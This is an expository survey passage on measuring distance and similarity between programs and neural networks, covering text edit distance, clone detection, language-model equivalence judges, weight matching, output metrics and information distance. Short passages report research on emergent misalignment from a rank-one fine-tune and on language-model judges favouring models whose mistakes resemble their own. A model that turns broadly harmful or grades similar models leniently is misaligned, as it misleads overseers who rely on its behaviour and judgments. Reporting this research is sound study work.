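So the argument from transitivity does not work against distances, but the arguments from disagreement and purpose still do. Blass and colleagues note that one could try to cluster programs using a reasonable metric, but that programs have no natural metric. They also quote the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou, who says that choosing the best clustering requires knowing what decision it will be used for. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on LukasM's post, expects algorithmic similarity to be either a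 brute empirical fact or a subjective matter, like a person's prior probabilities, rather than a reasonably non-arbitrary quantity like a centre of mass.

Kokotajlo doesn't argue for this at length in the comment, and dependence on a purpose is a milder problem than subjectivity. The distance between two cities depends on whether someone travels by road or by air, but it is definite once we know which. Similarly, the two programs for f(g(x)) are far apart if we measure distance by running time, and at distance 0 if we measure it by outputs. A later section shows that even equivalence is well defined for some restricted classes of algorithm.

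Even a fixed purpose can leave the level of detail open. LukasM gives the example of two programs that compute the absolute difference of x and y. Both check whether x is greater than y, then output x − y if it is and y − x if it isn't. But they use different subroutines for the check. One might compare the numbers digit by digit from the left, while the other repeatedly subtracts 1 from both until one reaches 0. A mistake in one subroutine would break only the program that uses it. LukasM wants a theory to recognise that the programs share an overall strategy, and also that they differ "at some level of resolution".

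A single distance between programs has to weigh how well their outlines match against how well the steps they carry out match. The outlines of the digit-comparison program and the counting program match line for line. But on the input (5000, 4000), the first finishes after comparing one digit, while the second counts down for 4,000 rounds, and almost none of those steps have a counterpart in the first.

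## Comparing the written form: source code and network weights

The simplest way to compare two programs is to compare their texts. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. The edit distance between "cat" and "coat" is 1. Edit distance is a metric. Only identical texts need no edits, and reversing an edit takes one edit, so the distance is the same in both directions. The triangle inequality holds because turning p into q and then q into r is one way to turn p into r, and the shortest way can't take more edits.

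Typo is at distance 1 from Subtract because only the "<" has changed. Renamed is much further away. The letter x occurs six times in Subtract's rule, and "first_remaining_length" is 21 characters longer than "x", so renaming x alone takes at least 126 insertions. Subtract's rule has fewer than 100 characters, so replacing it with any other text of that length takes fewer than 100 edits. A short version of Remainder is therefore nearer to Subtract than Renamed is, and so is text of that length that isn't a program.

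### Comparing syntax trees

A syntax tree records how the parts of a program fit inside one another. For example, "y − x" becomes a node for subtraction with two branches, y and x. The tree edit distance is the smallest number of node deletions, insertions and replacements needed to turn one tree into another. *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing* (Paaßen, 2018) proves that this distance has metric properties. Subtract's rule makes a tree of 20 nodes, nine for operations such as comparing and subtracting and eleven for variables. Typo differs from it in one node and Renamed in eleven. The length of a name no longer affects the distance, but Renamed is still further away than Typo.

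Researchers often convert this distance into a similarity score by dividing it by the number of nodes in the larger tree and subtracting the result from 1, as in *OpenClassGen* (2025). Typo then scores 0.95 against Subtract, and Renamed scores 0.45.

One fix is to ignore names. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) compares two programs by removing the leaves of their trees, where the names are, and counting how many of the reference program's subtrees also occur in the other program. Renamed now matches Subtract perfectly. But "x − y" also matches "y − x", so a faulty version of Subtract that takes the larger number from the smaller gets a perfect score too. Typo also gets a perfect score if the software that builds the tree stores comparison signs as leaves. The score isn't symmetric either, because a long program can contain every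 subtree of a short one but not the reverse.

Numbering the variables in order of first appearance works better. Subtract and Renamed then become the same text, while "x − y" and "y − x" stay different. But some names determine which method a program uses. A program that sorts a list with a single call to quicksort differs by only one name from one that calls mergesort.

Counting tree edits is good enough for some purposes. *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students* (2024) groups solutions by tree edits so that students can see different ones. It assumes that solutions a few edits apart probably use similar approaches. In its example, one pair of solutions is 56 edits apart and another is 530. If the assumption fails, a student misses an interesting solution, which is a small loss. The assumption doesn't cover solutions that are many edits apart, which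 may still share a method.

### Four types of clone

Software engineers call similar pieces of code clones and usually sort them into four types. The definitions below follow *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025), which notes that definitions vary between papers.

| Type | What may differ | Example: a clone of Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | layout and comments | Subtract with a comment added |
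| 2 | also names and fixed values | Renamed |
| 3 | also some statements | Typo |
| 4 | most of the text, if the function is the same | Remainder |

Typo counts as a Type 3 clone, although it never gives an answer, because the definition of Type 3 considers only the text. Table isn't strictly a Type 4 clone, because it gives wrong answers for some large numbers. The border between Types 3 and 4 is unclear because nobody has fixed how many statements can change before two programs stop being textually similar. Some detection tools work well on Types 1 and 2 but begin to do worse with Type 3, according to *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (2025).

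Even measuring how well the tools work on Type 4 has been difficult. Many researchers used BigCloneBench, a dataset of more than eight million pairs of Java functions. Its makers chose 43 common tasks, such as copying a file, and searched for functions that might perform them. Human judges marked the functions that did, even if the task was only a small part of what the function did. The makers then counted any two functions marked for the same task as clones, and no one checked the pairs. For copying a file, 3,084 marked functions and six model examples gave 4,772,505 pairs.

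Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked 406 of the pairs that share little text, and counted a pair as similar only if both functions had the same main purpose. They estimate that 93.9% of such pairs have the wrong label. In one case, the judges had marked two functions as transposing a matrix, but one computes distances between points and the other generates a random graph. The estimate would be lower if sharing any task were enough to count as similar. If all 42 pairs on which the two researchers initially disagreed are counted as similar, it falls only to 84.4%.

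The researchers estimate that the faulty labels could affect the results of 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed. About 97% of the labelled pairs in the full dataset are marked as clones, so a tool that calls every pair a clone scores 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a common measure of accuracy. High scores on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that a tool recognises shared behaviour.

### Language models as judges

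One can also ask a language model whether two programs always produce the same output. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, the models scored 76.4% on pairs that involved only renaming and 67.3% on pairs of contest solutions that used different algorithms. In the equivalent pairs of programs for graphics processors, the same calculation was arranged differently for speed. O3-mini correctly judged 27.5% of these pairs and 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones. The models seem to have treated large differences in structure as evidence of different behaviour.

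The opposite mistake also occurs. Sun, Uchôa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, found that o4-mini was right on 91% of the renaming pairs in EquiBench and 82% of the pairs that people had written independently. Among contest programs that behaved differently, o4-mini was more likely to call a pair equivalent if the two had similar structure, while overlap in wording had no significant effect. This is worrying for pairs like Subtract and Typo, which have almost identical structure.

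Newer models correct some of these mistakes. Sun and colleagues collected 81 pairs that o4-mini repeatedly got wrong and gave them to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both newer models were right on 19, and all three models failed on 24. These numbers don't measure the newer models' general error rates, because the pairs were selected for o4-mini's failures. The researchers also examined 72 of the cases in detail and attributed 17 of the apparent failures to problems with the dataset's labels.

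On short programs with small automatic changes, the best models judge equivalence almost perfectly. In *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-235B was right on 99.69% of pairs. But a model can judge a pair correctly without locating the difference. Mistral-Small-24B was right on 94.71% of pairs, yet when told that two programs behaved differently, it identified the responsible change only 54.44% of the time. No model could list all the changes in a valid order for more than 39.27% of pairs. The test includes reversed comparison signs, which are close to Typo's mistake, but it would exclude Typo itself because the researchers discarded changes that made a program run too long.

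Some tools give a distance between two programs instead of a yes-or-no answer. They turn each program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how far apart the lists are. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tried one such tool on six datasets other than BigCloneBench and found that it separated similar from dissimilar pairs almost perfectly. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that embeddings do better than general language models at matching programs across languages. But *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) notes that tools trained on one dataset can do much worse on another.

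Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that a tool can tell whether two programs use the same method, because a tool scores higher by grouping Subtract and Remainder together.

### Replacing a program by small edits

Another idea is to allow only edits that keep a program working. Grue_Slinky, who wrote *Distance Functions are Hard*, tried this with others and abandoned it. They worked with proofs, which correspond formally to programs, and wanted to count two proofs as similar if a series of small edits could turn one into the other, with every proof along the way valid.

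Suppose that proof A has 1,000 lines and that a small edit changes at most ten. Proof B proves the same theorem in one line, using a completely different idea. Adding B to the end of A is a small edit, and the result is still a valid proof. Further small edits can then delete A ten lines at a time, starting from its end. The proof stays valid after each deletion because no remaining line relies on a deleted one and B still proves the theorem. After 101 small edits, only B is left.

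The same trick works for programs. We can insert a ten-line insertion sort at the top of a 1,000-line mergesort program that sorts the list, outputs it and stops. The mergesort then never runs, so we can delete it ten lines at a time, and the program still sorts correctly after each deletion. We can then reverse the process to build up a long quicksort program and remove the insertion sort. Any two sorting programs therefore count as similar, so the relation is no better than comparing the functions they compute.

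Unlike in the chains of Blass and colleagues, one step here stands out as the one where the algorithm changes. Inserting the ten lines hands all the sorting to a different method, while deleting the other 1,000 lines makes no difference to what the computer does. Edit distance nevertheless counts the deletion as the larger change. Limiting each edit to 1% of the program's current length doesn't help. The deletions would have to stop once the program was just under 100 lines long, but the insertion sort would have been doing all the sorting since the first edit.

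Most people would accept deleting code that never runs, so a repair has to make the insertion count as a large change. Doubrovinski (2025) proposes a metric based on short translations, and a later section considers whether it can do this.

### Reordering the units of a network

The written form of a neural network is its list of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual distance between two such lists is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

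A very small network shows what goes wrong. Let relu(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the network compute

f(x) = relu(x) + 2 relu(−x).

A small network turns 3 into 3 and −3 into 6. It has two units, each with an input weight and an output weight. Listed unit by unit, the weights are (1, 1, −1, 2). Swapping the units changes the list to (−1, 2, 1, 1). The differences between the lists are 2, −1, −2 and 1, whose squares add up to 10, so the distance between them is √10, or about 3.16. But the network still computes the same function, because it adds the units' outputs and the order of addition doesn't matter.

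Changing the output weight 2 to 0 without swapping the units moves the list by a distance of only 2, but the network then outputs 0 for every negative input. Like the mistake in Typo, this small change to the written form makes the output wrong. Swapping the units is a larger change, but like renaming variables, it doesn't affect the output.

A layer of n units can be arranged in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. The network computes the same function in every order if each unit keeps its own input and output weights. Two networks could therefore compute the same function while their weights are far apart when compared position by position.

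The natural fix is to match the units before measuring. We define the distance between two networks as the smallest Euclidean distance over all reorderings of the units in one of them. This distance is a pseudometric, and it is 0 between the swapped network and the original. For a single layer, efficient algorithms can find the best matching. With several layers, finding it is much harder, because reordering one layer also rearranges the input weights of the next.

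Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa made this approach well known in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). One of their procedures matches one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. After matching, they could average the weights of two separately trained image classifiers with little or no loss of accuracy, at least when the networks were wide enough. This suggests that much of the apparent distance between such networks came from the order of their units. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have further symmetries, such as rotations of their internal coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accounts for these and reports similar results for some separately trained transformers.

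Even after we match the order, different weights can give our small network the same function. For any positive number c, we can multiply a unit's input weight by c and divide its output weight by c without changing the function. With c = 1000, the unit with weights 1 and 1 gets weights 1000 and 0.001, which moves the list by about 999. We can remove this difference by rescaling each unit so that its input weight is 1 or −1 before comparing. But we could also split a unit into two copies, each with half the output weight. This keeps the function the same but makes the list longer, so the Euclidean distance between the old and new lists is undefined.

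### Small changes to a language model's weights

Matching units only helps with large changes to the weights that don't affect what the network computes. Setting the weight 2 to 0 still counts as a distance of 2 after matching, because swapping the units would only increase the distance. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that even in a language model with billions of weights, setting a single one to 0 can leave the model unable to produce sensible text. Removing thousands of other large weights did far less damage, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance.

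Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, can also change a model's behaviour with very few adjustable numbers. A layer's weights form a grid W, which turns a list of inputs x into Wx. A rank-one change adds a grid built from just two lists, u and v, so that the output becomes

Wx + (v · x)u,

where v · x is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The change can therefore only add more or less of one fixed pattern u, depending on how strongly the input matches v. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

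*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training a single rank-one change on bad advice in a narrow area can make a model broadly harmful, even in its answers to unrelated questions. The change wasn't necessarily small in Euclidean distance, because a rank-one change alters most of the weights in the grid and can be arbitrarily large. But the result shows that counting the numbers needed to describe a change, like measuring how far the weights move, can badly underestimate its effect on behaviour.

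## Comparing outputs, alone and inside larger programs

Deleting code that never runs changes a program's text but not its outputs, and so does reordering the units of a network. A distance that compares only outputs ignores all such edits. Let f and g be the functions that two programs compute, with numbers as outputs. There are three common ways to measure how far apart they are:

- the worst-case distance is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over the inputs x under consideration;
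- the average distance is the mean of |f(x) − g(x)|, with more weight on more probable inputs;
- the disagreement rate is the probability that f(x) and g(x) differ at all.

Each of these is a pseudometric on programs. For the disagreement rate, the triangle inequality holds because wherever f and h differ, g differs from at least one of them.

All three put Subtract at distance 0 from Renamed, as they should. But they also put Subtract at distance 0 from Remainder, because the two programs always give the same answer, though Subtract often takes more rounds. Telling the two methods apart requires comparing their internal steps, which a later section covers.

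The three distances can also rank programs differently. A program that adds 1 to every correct answer disagrees with Subtract on every input, but only by 1. Table agrees with Subtract on a million pairs but is off by 4,999 on (5000, 5000).

### The choice of inputs

None of these definitions determines which inputs to consider. On pairs of numbers up to 1,000, Table is at distance 0 from Subtract by all three. For any other pair it returns 1, which is correct only when the two numbers share no prime factor. Two large random numbers are both divisible by 2 with probability 1/4, both divisible by 3 with probability 1/9, and both divisible by a prime p with probability 1/p². The probability that they share no prime factor is therefore

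(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/25)(1 − 1/49)… = 6/π² ≈ 0.61.

Table gets the other 39% wrong. Nobody can pick from all positive whole numbers with equal probability, so "random" here means random up to some limit, and the disagreement rate depends on that limit. With a limit of 2,000, a quarter of the pairs are in the table and the rate is about 29%.

As the limit rises, the disagreement rate settles at 39%, but the average distance keeps growing. Two large random numbers have greatest common divisor g with probability about 0.61/g², and Table is then off by g − 1. Each g therefore adds roughly 0.61/g to the average distance, and the sum of these terms over all g has no upper bound. So how far Table is from Subtract depends on whether we count errors or measure their size.

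If we count Typo's missing outputs as disagreements, the rates are as follows.

| Program | Disagreement with Subtract, pairs up to 1,000 | Disagreement with Subtract, large random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | 0% | 0% |
| Remainder | 0% | 0% |
| Table | 0% | about 39% |
| Typo | 100% | 100% |

Typo differs from Subtract in one comparison, but it is as far from Subtract as possible. Even a program that outputs 1 for every pair is nearer, since it is right 61% of the time.

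Which inputs to compare programs on depends on how the programs will be used. Table works as well as Subtract for a pupil who simplifies small fractions, but is useless for someone who works with six-digit numbers. A later section describes a similar choice in comparing reward functions, which score what an agent does.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, such as halting on every input or computing the same function as Subtract. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

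No such procedure can exist, because it would also solve the halting problem. For any program A and input i, we can write a new program that first runs A on i, ignores the result, and then runs Subtract on (x, y). If A halts on i, the new program computes the same function as Subtract. If A runs forever, the new program never outputs anything. A procedure that could always determine whether the new program matches Subtract could therefore determine whether A halts on i, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all programs.

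Approximating the distance doesn't help. The disagreement rate between the new program and Subtract is either 0 or 1, so an estimate with a guaranteed error below 0.5 would also reveal whether A halts.

Considering only programs that always halt doesn't help either. Suppose a program runs A on i for x + y steps, outputs 0 if A has halted by then, and otherwise outputs the greatest common divisor of x and y. This program always halts, but it computes the same function as Subtract only if A never halts on i.

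Many particular programs can still be compared despite the theorem. For example, it is easy to prove that Subtract and Remainder compute the same function, because every round of either program preserves the greatest common divisor. If two programs halt quickly, one can also estimate how often they disagree by running them on 1,000 random inputs. For Table and Subtract on large pairs, the estimate would fall within about three percentage points of 39% in 95% of such tests.

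Sampling is weaker evidence that two programs are identical. If they agree on 1,000 random inputs, their true rate of disagreement is probably below 0.3%, but it may not be 0. In theory, two networks can differ in ways that no feasible amount of ordinary testing would find.

A limit on waiting time can also distort the estimate. With a limit of 10,000 rounds, Typo fails on every pair, but Subtract also fails on (1000000, 1) because it needs 999,999 rounds.

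### Agreement between trained models

Trained models make mistakes, so an output distance has more to measure. But a rate of agreement means little unless we know how much agreement to expect by chance. In a small informal test, an Othello player reconsidered 144 positions from games played five years earlier and chose the same move in 57% of them. This is far above chance, since there were nine legal moves on average. The player left out most openings, which often repeated from game to game, and the last few moves, which are easier to calculate. Including them would probably have raised the figure.

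For models that answer questions, the amount of chance agreement depends on accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. For two models that are right half the time, the figure is 50%. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this by calculating

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

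Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions. If each model is 90% accurate, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. If each is 50% accurate, it is (0.91 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.82.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes CAPA, a measure that counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and miss the same 20. If their answers were independent, they would both be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and would choose the same wrong option with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.013. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.653. If the models choose the same wrong option every time, CAPA is 1. If they always choose different wrong options, they agree on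 only 80 questions, and CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Error consistency is 1 in both cases.

CAPA can also use the probability that each model gives to each option. Observed agreement is then the probability that two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer independently from its own probabilities. Suppose a model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on questions with two options. It agrees with itself with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is also the chance agreement, so its CAPA with itself is 0. Its distance from itself under 1 − CAPA is therefore 1, so 1 − CAPA isn't a pseudometric, which would require that distance to be 0.

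Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study what happens when language models grade or train each other. Nine models judged other models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The link between similarity and score weakened when the researchers controlled for accuracy, but remained significant for every judge.

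They also trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones. The stronger models improved more on tasks where their mistakes were less like those of the weaker models. They then compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. If this trend continues, a model that checks another's work will increasingly miss the same errors. However, the models date from about 2024 or earlier, and the results are correlations on multiple-choice questions. To show that similarity causes these effects, researchers would have to make models less similar without making them less capable.

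Goel and colleagues also cite an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes can serve as a proxy for mechanisms. The greatest-common-divisor programs show two ways this can fail. Subtract and Remainder make no mistakes, so observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0. Table and the program that always outputs 1 make exactly the same mistakes on large pairs, although Table first checks for a stored answer. In trained models, similar mistakes may still be reasonable evidence of similar mechanisms, but the strength of that evidence depends on the questions.

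### The largest difference a context can reveal

When programmers replace part of a large program, for example to make it faster, they need to know how much the replacement could change the behaviour of the whole. A context C is a larger program with a gap, and C[M] is the program formed by putting program M in that gap. The context distance between programs M and N is the largest difference in observable behaviour between C[M] and C[N] over all contexts C, or the least upper bound of these differences if there is no largest one.

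In *Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms*, Crubillé and Dal Lago (2017) study this distance for programs that can flip coins. They write their programs in versions of the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs are functions. They usually observe the probability that the whole program halts, so the distance lies between 0 and 1.

The five programs use no randomness, so this distance between any two of them is either 0 or 1. Suppose a context gives the program the input (3000, 2000) and halts only if the answer is 1000. It halts with Subtract and not with Table, so the distance between them is 1. It would be 1 even if Table were wrong on only one pair of inputs. Subtract and Remainder are at distance 0, unless contexts can measure time or inspect the program's text. Context distance therefore removes the need to choose inputs, but only by giving every difference in output the maximum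 weight.

When programs can flip coins, distances between 0 and 1 are possible. Let Halt be a program that always halts, and let Coin be a program that halts with probability 1/2 and otherwise runs forever. If a context can use the program only once, the distance between them is 1/2. Suppose instead that a context runs n copies of the program one after another and halts only if all of them do. With Halt it always halts, but with Coin it halts with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The difference is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 0.75 for two copies and over 0.999 for ten. If there is no limit on n, the context distance is 1.

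The same contexts can separate Halt from a program that fails only once in a million runs. If a context runs five million copies of the program, the chance that at least one fails is over 99%. So a program that almost always works is as far from Halt as one that never works.

### When every distance becomes 0 or 1

Copying doesn't always have this effect. Let Loop be a program that never halts. A context that runs copies of Coin in sequence gets stuck as soon as one copy fails to halt, so extra copies only make it less likely to finish. Crubillé and Dal Lago prove that the distance between Loop and Coin stays at 1/2 in their language with copying. If two programs halt with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, then n copies run in sequence all halt with probabilities 0.9ⁿ and 0.8ⁿ. The difference rises from 0.1 for one copy to about 0.27 for six, then falls.

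Context distance also provably collapses in two other settings, so any two programs that contexts can copy are at distance 0 or 1.

In one of these settings, every program halts, and we observe the probability that it outputs "true". Contexts can then run a program many times and collect statistics. Suppose one program outputs "true" 50% of the time and another 51%. A context could run 100,000 copies of a program and output "true" if more than 50.5% of them do. It would output "true" less than 0.1% of the time with the first program and more than 99.9% of the time with the second. The proof uses the same idea with a smooth cut-off instead of a sharp one. Every copy must halt, because otherwise the context might never finish counting.

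In the other setting, programs may run forever, but contexts can run several copies at the same time and continue as soon as one of them halts. With n copies of Coin, such a context continues with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, while with Loop it never does, so the distance between Coin and Loop becomes 1. To separate programs with other probabilities, a context arranges the copies in groups and halts only if at least one copy in every group halts. If a program halts with probability p, then r groups of m copies make the context halt with probability

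(1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)ʳ.

With 8.6 million groups of 20 copies each, this probability is about 91% for p = 0.6 and less than 0.1% for p = 0.5. Larger groups, in suitable numbers, bring the difference between these two probabilities arbitrarily close to 1.

After the collapse, the distance can distinguish only whether two programs are equivalent, not how similar they are. By Rice's theorem, equivalence is undecidable in general.

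### Limiting how often a context uses a program

The simplest way to avoid the collapse is to prohibit copying. Crubillé and Dal Lago (2018), in *Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms*, work in an affine language, where functions use their arguments at most once. They prove that contexts in this language are no better at separating two programs than simple tests that pass each program a sequence of arguments. This makes the distance easier to study, but an affine language can express far fewer computations than an ordinary one.

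A less drastic solution is to count how often a context uses the program. The programming language Fuzz has types that record how sensitive a program's output is to changes in its input. Gavazzo (2018), in *Quantitative Behavioural Reasoning for Higher-order Effectful Programs*, extends Fuzz to programs with effects such as coin flips, and defines distances that satisfy

distance(C[M], C[N]) ≤ s × distance(M, N)

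for any context C that uses its program s times. Halt and Coin are at distance 1/2. The bound for a context that uses its program twice is therefore 1, which is no help because probabilities never differ by more than that. But suppose a program fails once in a million runs. A context that uses it 1,000 times can raise its distance from Halt from 0.000001 to at most 0.001. This is the kind of guarantee that an engineer could use, as long as she knows how often the rest of the system will call the program.

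Crubillé and Dal Lago note that cryptographers have a similar definition, in which an adversary plays the part of the context. Two systems are computationally indistinguishable if no adversary with realistic computing power can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. In each of these approaches, the distance depends on the choice of what contexts are allowed to do.

### Distances that are functions

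The sine of x is close to x when x is small, so a programmer might replace sin(x) with x to save time. At x = 0.1 the two differ by less than 0.0002, but at x = 100 they differ by more than 100. The worst-case distance over all real numbers is infinite, although the replacement is harmless in a program that only uses small values of x.

Dal Lago, Gavazzo and Yoshimizu (2019), in *Differential Logical Relations Part I*, develop an earlier proposal to make the distance itself a function. For sine and the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, the distance is

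δ(x, ε) = |sin x − x| + ε.

Here x is the input to one program, and ε bounds how much the other program's input may differ from it. At x = 0.1 with an input error of up to 0.01, the outputs differ by at most about 0.0102. If the next step doubles its input, the error after that step is at most about 0.0203. One can follow an error through a large program this way without having to restrict copying.

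A distance of this kind also describes Table much better than a single number does. If we ignore input errors, Table's distance from Subtract is 0 for every pair up to 1,000 and g − 1 for every other pair, where g is the greatest common divisor. But two distances of this kind often can't be ranked, because each is smaller than the other on some inputs. On (6, 4), Table is nearer to Subtract than the program that adds 1 to every answer, but on (5000, 5000) it is further away. To say which program is nearer overall, we must still decide how much each input matters.

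These distances also violate the metric axioms. The identity function's distance from itself is ε, because inputs that differ by ε give outputs that differ by ε. Dal Lago, Hoshino and Pistone (2026) explain in *On the Metric Nature of (Differential) Logical Relations* that only constant functions have distance zero from themselves. They show that the distances still obey weaker rules, including a triangle inequality but not full symmetry.

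Dal Lago and colleagues also asked whether contexts determine a single distance of this kind. Contexts do determine a single equivalence relation, in which two programs are equivalent if there is no visible difference between them in any context. Any broader relation would either equate programs that visibly differ or stop holding when the programs are placed in some context. For function-valued distances in their language, Dal Lago and colleagues prove that no corresponding broadest choice exists, so researchers who want one of these distances have to choose it on other grounds.

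### Programs at a distance from themselves

A distance from oneself that isn't zero may seem like a defect, but it can be useful for describing unfinished computations. A partial metric p allows such distances and satisfies

- p(x, x) ≤ p(x, y), so nothing is nearer to x than x is;
- p(x, y) = p(y, x);
- p(x, y) ≤ p(x, z) + p(z, y) − p(z, z), a stricter triangle inequality;
- if p(x, x) = p(x, y) = p(y, y), then x and y are identical.

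*The Lambda Calculus is Quantifiable* (Maestracci and Pistone, 2024) gives the example of intervals. Suppose a program is calculating a number and has so far narrowed it to between 3 and 4. The distance between two intervals is the length of the shortest interval that contains both, so the interval from 3 to 4 is at distance 1 both from itself and from the interval from 3.1 to 3.2, which could be a later stage of the same calculation. Once the program has determined the number exactly, the interval shrinks to a point and its distance from itself is 0.

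Maestracci and Pistone use partial metrics to relate the distance between two programs to distances between their finite approximations. Distances between whole programs are generally undecidable, but those between finite approximations are often computable.

Their simplest example has only two items, which can be read as "no output yet" and "output". "No output yet" is at distance 1 from both items, and "output" is at distance 0 from itself. After 500 rounds on (1000, 1), neither Subtract nor Typo has produced an output. The distance between the two runs is then 1, but each run is also at distance 1 from itself, so this isn't evidence that the programs differ. After 999 rounds, Subtract outputs 1, and its run is then at distance 0 from itself. Typo never produces an output, so its run stays at distance 1 from itself.

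## Comparing by the length of the shortest translation

Subtract and Renamed have very different texts, but the short instruction "replace x with one name and y with another" turns one into the other. We could measure how far apart two texts are by the length of the shortest instruction that translates between them. Kolmogorov complexity makes this precise. The complexity K(x) of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. If x is a record of a million coin flips, K(x) is almost certainly about a million. But if y is the same record backwards, K(x | y) is tiny, because the program only has to reverse its input.

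Conditional complexity, K(x | y), isn't symmetric. A very short program can turn a long random text into an empty one, but no short program can restore the text from the empty one. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) gives this as the reason K(x | y) alone is unsuitable as a distance. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) uses the length of the shortest program that produces each text from the other.

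One program can do both jobs more cheaply than two. Suppose x is 1100 and y is 1010. They differ in the second and third positions, which we can record as 0110. Flipping those positions turns x into y, and it also turns y into x. In the same way, two unrelated random texts of n bits need a program of only about n bits, not 2n. Bennett and colleagues prove that the information needed in the two directions can always overlap like this, so the information distance is about

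max(K(x | y), K(y | x)).

The error grows at most with the logarithm of the distance. Bauwens (2020) proves in *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance* that the error stays below a constant for two texts of equal length, unless the texts are very close.

### A distance that finds every likeness

Bennett and colleagues call this distance universal, in a sense that they define exactly. They consider every metric D on texts that meets two further conditions:

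- some procedure can approach D(x, y) from above, with estimates that never rise;
- for each x, the sum of 2 to the power −D(x, y) over all other texts y is at most 1.

The condition on the sum means that at most 2ᵈ texts lie within distance d of any given text, so it excludes the metric that puts all different texts at distance 1. For every D that qualifies, there is a constant c such that the information distance between any two texts x and y is at most D(x, y) + c.

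The proof starts with a program that, given x, lists all the texts within distance d of it. The list has at most 2ᵈ entries, so d bits are enough to pick out y. A program that turns x into y therefore needs about d bits, plus a constant for the instructions that make the list.

If any distance of this kind detects a similarity between two texts, the information distance does too. For example, a photograph and its negative differ at every point, but a short program can convert one into the other, so the information distance between them is small.

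The information distance counts every kind of likeness, not just likeness of method, which is a drawback for comparing programs. Subtract's text written backwards is very near Subtract, although no machine could run it. Typo is near too, since only one sign has to change. Even Table is fairly near, because a short program can take Subtract's text, run it on every pair of numbers up to 1,000 and write the million answers into a table. The information distance ignores how long a translation takes to run, so the million calculations don't increase the distance. In the other direction, a program can ignore Table and simply print Subtract, whose text is short. Renamed is probably further from Subtract than Typo is, because the translation has to supply the new names.

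### Relative distance and file compression

The information distance also does not adjust for size. In *The Similarity Metric*, Li, Chen and colleagues consider two related bacteria, *E. coli*, with about 4.8 million base pairs in its genome, and *H. influenzae*, with about 1.9 million. The information distance would place *H. influenzae* closer to an unrelated bacterium with a short genome than to *E. coli*, because there is less to describe. They therefore divide the distance by the larger of K(x) and K(y), which gives a number between about 0 and 1, and prove that this normalised distance is universal among relative distances of a similar kind.

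The normalized algorithmic information distance cannot be computed, and it is hard to estimate even crudely. Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020) show in *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* that, for any error below 1/2, no procedure that revises its estimate in only one direction ends up within that error on every pair. With a suitable choice of language, always guessing 1/2 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

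In practice, researchers replace K with the size of a compressed file. If C(x) is the compressed size of x, and C(xy) that of the two files joined together, the normalised compression distance is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two files compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes. If they have nothing in common, the joined file compresses to about 2,200 bytes and the distance is 1. If the compressor can describe much of one file by referring back to the other, the joined file might compress to 1,500 bytes, and the distance is (1,500 − 1,000)/1,200, or about 0.42.

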